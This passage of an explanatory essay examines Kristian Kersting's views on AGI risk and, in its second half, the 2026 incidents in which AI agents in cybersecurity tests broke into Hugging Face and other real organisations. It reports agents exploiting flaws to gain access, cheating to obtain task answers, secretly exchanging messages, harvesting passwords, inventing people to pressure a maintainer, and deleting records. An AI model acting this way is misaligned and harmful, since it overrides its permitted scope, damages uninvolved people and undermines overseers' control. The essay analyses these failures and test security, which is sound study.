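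The argument would work if human minds escaped Gödel's limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have defended that view, but most logicians reject it, and Kersting did not rely on it. He then turned to the definition he thought people really mean, a system that can do any task that a human, perhaps even the most intelligent human, can do. He offered a legal argument against this version.

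### Does the ban on cloning apply?

Germany prohibits human cloning, and Kersting saw no difference between cloning a person biologically and doing it with silicon circuits. On his reading, researchers in Germany may study AGI as an idea but must not build it. He called this his premise and said he would like to know how lawyers see it.

The wording of the law contradicts him. Section 6 of the Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to artificially create a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. Software has no genetic information and is not an embryo. German courts cannot extend the ban to similar cases, because the constitution allows punishment only for acts that were already crimes by law when they were committed. Parliament would have to pass a new law to cover software.

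The argument is more interesting as a moral comparison. People object to cloning partly because it treats a human being as something to manufacture to a pattern. That objection might also apply to a machine built to copy a particular person, or to one with experiences of its own. It is less clear why it should apply to a system that merely does the same work as people by other means, and Kersting himself warned against defining AGI only by comparison with humans.

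Even a valid ban would not make AGI less likely in the United States or China, where companies are doing most of the work. A ban also fits awkwardly with Kersting's wish to talk about other things, because if building AGI is as objectionable as cloning a person, governments have good reason to discuss it before anyone succeeds. Hoos drew this conclusion at the briefing.

### Hoos's case for acting early

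Hoos said that research aimed at creating AGI should be banned outright, though he admitted that this was a drastic demand. He said that nobody in Germany could get public funding or a university post to clone humans, and that the state could treat research aimed at AGI the same way.

He agreed with Kersting that AGI was still far off, but thought that society was not remotely ready to handle it responsibly. He used AGI to mean AI that equals or surpasses people across the whole range of intellectual abilities. He asked how many people would still work in a factory if its owner could buy a robot for every job. He expected inequality to grow, and doubted that people would be happy with nothing to do, since many find purpose in work.

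On existential risk, Hoos saw no technical reason for progress to stop once AI reached human level, and expected it to continue very quickly. He would then worry a great deal about losing control. Developers could build in safeguards, he argued, but intelligence helps a system get around them.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI would surpass human level quickly. AI could plausibly surpass it at some point, since there is no reason to think human ability is a maximum and machines already exceed it in many fields. AI that can do research could also help build its successor, but experiments would still take time, and chips and electricity are limited. Kersting did not address whether AI could surpass human level or how quickly. He discussed how much attention AGI should get, but did not say what would happen if someone built it.

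Hoos compared the situation to the risk of an asteroid impact, saying it would be foolish to start taking that risk seriously only after astronomers had found an asteroid due to hit in three years. The comparison is useful for thinking about preparation, but unlike an asteroid, AGI will exist only if someone builds it, so a ban is an option.

A milder version of Hoos's demand has since found wider support. In October 2025, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support, as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. Hoos had set no such conditions in 2023, although he spoke of limits that one should not cross "at present".

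### Do the warnings distract from present problems?

Kersting accepted the asteroid comparison but used it to argue against giving AGI so much attention. He said people think about impacts but don't consider them as important as climate change, whereas since the open letters they had been discussing a possible AGI as if it were just as important. He was somewhat afraid that this might serve as a smokescreen, and he wanted to work on current problems instead. He mentioned FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the social and ethical effects of AI, and the general AI conference AAAI. He said he was deliberately taking the opposite side to keep the discussion going, so the remark may overstate his view.

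The argument is that public attention is limited, and warnings about AGI take up a good deal of it, leaving less for present harms that deserve it more. Heesen went further and called OpenAI's talk of a malicious superintelligence a clever marketing trick, because the company also offered the tools to deal with it. In April 2023, Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich had similarly complained that the letter asking for a pause used up attention that other AI issues needed, but he agreed with the signatories that probably nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably harmless (TUM, 2023).

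Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, note that critics have made such arguments mainly in the media, with little rigorous treatment in academic work. In their philosophical analysis, they reconstruct three common objections to concern about existential risk, including the distraction argument. Setting that argument out in steps is helpful because one step is a claim about how people react, which researchers can test.

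Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their three online experiments, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not distract them from present harms. Participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity.

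This is good evidence against the idea that one fear displaces the other in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about Kersting's main concern, the topics of public debate. Reading a few headlines in a survey takes little attention, while newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited staff and money. A parliament could neglect discrimination by AI even if voters still cared about it. To test that, researchers would have to follow news coverage, research funding and legislation over several years.

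Hoos himself is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. He signed the letter asking for a pause and explained in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that he wanted time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out rules for them. He spent most of that interview on the market power of Microsoft and Google, product safety and a public European research centre. At the 2023 briefing he agreed "one hundred per cent" that concern about asteroids is no excuse for neglecting the climate. He was more worried about AI-made manipulation in the coming year's elections than about AGI. But he was glad NASA has people working on asteroids, and he wanted some AI researchers to work on the risks of AGI, without letting the subject dominate public debate.

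The two men held similar views on how attention should be divided. Their remaining difference depends largely on how likely AGI is in the next few decades. If it is as unlikely as a major asteroid impact, a small group of specialists is enough. If Legg or even Erdil is roughly right about the timing, a small group is not enough, and Kersting needs a better reason for ranking AGI far below climate change than that it is far off.

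German newspapers and broadcasters are still having this argument. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) asked in September whether doomsday scenarios distract from real dangers. The same week, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reported that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a pause in AI development after several incidents in which AI systems acted on their own. A company can have selfish reasons for asking competitors to slow down, but such incidents also make it harder to separate present problems from future ones, because loss of control is now partly a present problem.

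### Where the idea comes from, and who profits

Kersting's last objection concerned the origins of AGI. Liwicki had mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "singularity" in 2045, when AI will far surpass human intelligence. Kersting replied that Kurzweil is a leading representative of technological posthumanism, the hope that technology will carry people into a new form of existence. He asked who would be allowed into this paradise and who would have to stay outside. Anyone who traces AGI back to such hopes, he said, has to discuss that question too. Hoos found this part of the discussion rather abstruse and stayed out of it.

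It is fair to ask people who want to build AGI who benefits, but the answer has little bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous. Many people who warn about AGI share none of Kurzweil's hopes, and the signatories of the 2025 call included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. If some developers do want to replace humans with something better, that is a reason to take the warnings more seriously.

Kersting also pointed to commercial motives. He called Q*, a rumoured OpenAI algorithm that was in the news at the time, the next big sales hit. Nobody outside the company knew more about it than its two-character name, so he offered to talk about "Z*" instead. He also noted that Elon Musk had wanted a six-month pause and had his own AI system six months later.

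At the end of the briefing, Kersting disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that developed language models, so that nobody would misunderstand his remarks. He had already written about the company in *The German AI Angst* (Kersting, 2021), a column for the newspaper *Die Welt*, where he complained that officials had rejected a joint project by Aleph Alpha and researchers in Darmstadt and Tübingen without a hearing. The column blames superficial knowledge and vague fears for holding back German AI, though it does not mention superintelligence.

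An investor in an AI company may gain if the public worries less about AI. At the same briefing, however, Kersting called for regulation and for open models in public hands, and such models could compete with a company like Aleph Alpha. He also argued for deriving closed models from the open ones, because companies struggle to make money when everything is open.

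## How does Kersting judge the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. Kersting blamed badly secured tests and warned against treating the software as if it had a will of its own. Later evidence supports much of his view, but the models also behaved worse than he acknowledged.

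### What happened

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to a set of very hard hacking tasks they were being tested on. According to OpenAI (2026), they had no direct internet access and got it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents meant to work separately had found ways to exchange messages, and that they also took over parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

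Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident from January.

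AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 in which AISI tested it. In the worst run, an agent tried and failed to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to put pressure on a maintainer. AISI found that no harm had resulted and pointed out that no agent had escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off part of the system where it runs.

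### A badly secured test?

Kersting discussed the incidents on 25 August 2026, at the press briefing where he also defended giving models explicit rules. According to Science Media Center Germany's machine-generated transcript, he called for avoiding both euphoria and alarmism. He said the same ability that helps a layperson program can also help someone write malware, and that the evidence on harms and benefits to society is still at an early stage.

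Kersting compared the incidents to a crash test at the TÜV, a German vehicle inspection organisation. If a car went through the wall and hit a spectator, he argued, everyone would ask whether the safety precautions had been good enough rather than marvel at how capable the car was. He found that question missing from the press coverage of AI.

He was right about the precautions. All three organisations had switched off or weakened the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that this was intentional in its own tests and in AISI's. The company later found that the filters of Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied closely. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened without the open internet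 connection. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that it had no live monitoring designed for the test.

But Kersting also said that Anthropic had explicitly told its models to try to get out, which is wrong for these incidents. Anthropic's prompts asked the models to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but did not tell them to leave the test. Kersting may have been thinking of an earlier test, in which Anthropic's researchers did ask Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a secure container. He also seems to have confused Anthropic with OpenAI, since he then immediately mentioned Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked.

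The crash-test comparison fits AISI and Anthropic best, because their tests had practically no wall. OpenAI's tests did have one, a sandbox, but its models found a way through it that the company's engineers did not know about. Geiping said at the briefing that this happened partly because models had become much more capable. Models from six months earlier could not have done it, because they could not keep searching for weaknesses for days or weeks. At that time nobody had asked whether a model could break such a sandbox, so OpenAI may have spent less on its own than it should have. He agreed with Kersting that developers can build better sandboxes, or simply disconnect them from the internet.

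Anthropic's incidents support Geiping's view less clearly. The models used basic techniques in the three incidents the company described in July, and the incident from January involved an early version of an older model. New hacking skills were evidently not always necessary. But all of these agents were persistent, actively working for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

Lauscher said the risk comes from how people use the models. A few years ago, she said, nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools, or set it a hacking task, so it would have had no opportunity to leave its test environment. In her view, greater ability does not by itself make a model riskier, but it leads people to give the model more tasks, tools and access. Kersting asked whether anyone had measured a higher risk, and nobody has a good figure. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour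 is in other settings, and when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found no further case as severe as its four.

### What the models did once they were outside

A secure test would have protected Hugging Face and the other targets, but not explained why the models kept attacking them. AISI (2026) explained in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this question matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. Anthropic had removed the filters but not the models' safety training, so one would expect a well-trained model to stop when it reaches people who have nothing to do with its task.

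Anthropic's first explanation was similar to Kersting's. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued.

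AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it questions about the scope of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem also appeared in other companies' models but was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

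These results came out after the briefing, so Kersting could not have considered them, but they show a gap in his comparison. After an accident like the one he described, engineers would build a stronger wall and also examine a car that kept going after its sensors had detected a person.

The attack rate in the replay may be higher than it would be against real people, because the replay was a simulation and a model could correctly assume so. The original incident, however, involved a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

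Newer models did better when Anthropic replicated its own worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

### Do the models have motives?

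Kersting objected to how people described the incidents. He called "breaking out" a very human term because it suggests that a system knows it is locked in. When Geiping said that the models had been motivated to solve their test tasks, Kersting interrupted him. He argued that motivation requires self-interest and a kind of self-awareness, which AI does not yet have. He did not want people to imagine a system that sits around wondering which weakness to exploit today.

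Geiping was willing to give up the word "motivation" and considered the choice largely a question of semantics. His main point was that a model working on a task pursues intermediate goals, such as getting internet access, because they help with the task.

According to OpenAI's full report, published the day after the briefing, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly assumed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and instead collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Anyone who wants to predict or prevent such behaviour has to ask what the agents were trying to achieve, whether or not they experience anything.

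None of this requires self-interest, however. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Kersting's objection is therefore a fair correction to stories about machines that want to be free. But it is weak reassurance, because the agents' lack of self-interest did not help the organisations they broke into.

Lauscher also wanted to distinguish autonomy from will and consciousness, but she expected autonomy to increase considerably because companies expect to make money from it. Geiping said that real loss of control would mean a model copying itself to another server and its developers being unable to get it back. He stressed that this had not happened and called it a question for the coming year. He also said that none of the incidents had caused any damage. That was too favourable, since Opus 4.7 downloaded user data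 in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's September report.

### Do companies gain from alarming stories?

As in 2023, Kersting pointed to commercial interests. He said that a great deal of money has gone into AI without any certainty of a return, and that companies preparing to sell shares want to earn money. He thought one should bear this in mind, though he did not claim that it played a role everywhere. He also thought that governments use AI for geopolitical leverage, and asked why an American company would want Europe to become strong in it.

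Lauscher had a similar reservation. She considered the companies' accounts realistic and useful, but noted that they also bring the companies publicity and are not independent.

A desire for publicity cannot explain the incidents themselves. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion several days before OpenAI admitted its part. AISI, which has no shares to sell, reported similar behaviour, and Anthropic played down its models' role in its first report. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

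### What Kersting wants

Kersting said every colleague he knew was glad of regulation. He mainly wants governments to decide where AI systems may be used. Geiping had explained how hard it is to remove knowledge about biological weapons from a model without removing the biology that medicine needs. Kersting replied that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as having the means to build it. A model can explain how to bake a pizza, he said, but it has no oven. A small model that runs a factory machine may not need any knowledge of biology.

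This is a good argument for controlling laboratories and materials, and for using specialised models where they are enough. It does not apply to cyberattacks, which require neither a laboratory nor materials, or to a person who has a laboratory and lacks only the knowledge.

Second, he demands secure test environments. He could not understand why developers who fear a system will do harm are allowed to connect it to the internet. The testers are making their environments more secure. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing live monitoring, and OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes.

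He also argued for an independent German AI safety institute. Germany was discussing one at national level, and he believed the decision to found it had already been made. He wanted its location chosen for expertise, with a network to bring in skills from elsewhere, and he cited Britain as an example of this working well. AISI's handling of its own incident partly supports his view. It made the same kind of mistake as the companies, but it stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, published an account a week later and then investigated both the model's behaviour and its own security. It can run such tests because the companies trust it with models whose filters are off. A German institute would need similar agreements with American companies, which Kersting did not mention.

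Better public understanding of AI is meant to support all of this. Kersting wants citizens to be able to join the discussion and, above all, politicians to be able to make decisions. He complained that his team still could not release a language model it had developed, because nobody knew who would bear which legal obligations. At an earlier event in Frankfurt, which hessian.AI describes in *AI is changing everything*, he said AI systems need a "constitution" and companies should not set the ethical rules.

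Finally, he wants Europe to build its own open models. He is working on one that appears in the transcript as "so viel" ("so much"), probably a mishearing of SOOFI, a German project for open language models. Another garbled name, "Teuten", must be Teuken-7B, a model for 24 European languages. Fraunhofer (2026), the German research organisation, describes it as competitive with Mistral and Meta models trained on two to almost four times as much text. Kersting conceded that no European group has the infrastructure to build on the largest scale. He cared more about acquiring the expertise than about having the best model, and suggested that AI might deserve the kind of public funding that high-energy physics receives.

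If the agents did harm because testers had turned the safeguards down, as Kersting argues, then capable open models are a problem, because anyone can download one and run it without safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack on its systems. Kersting did not say at the briefing how capable a model could become before its developers should stop publishing it.
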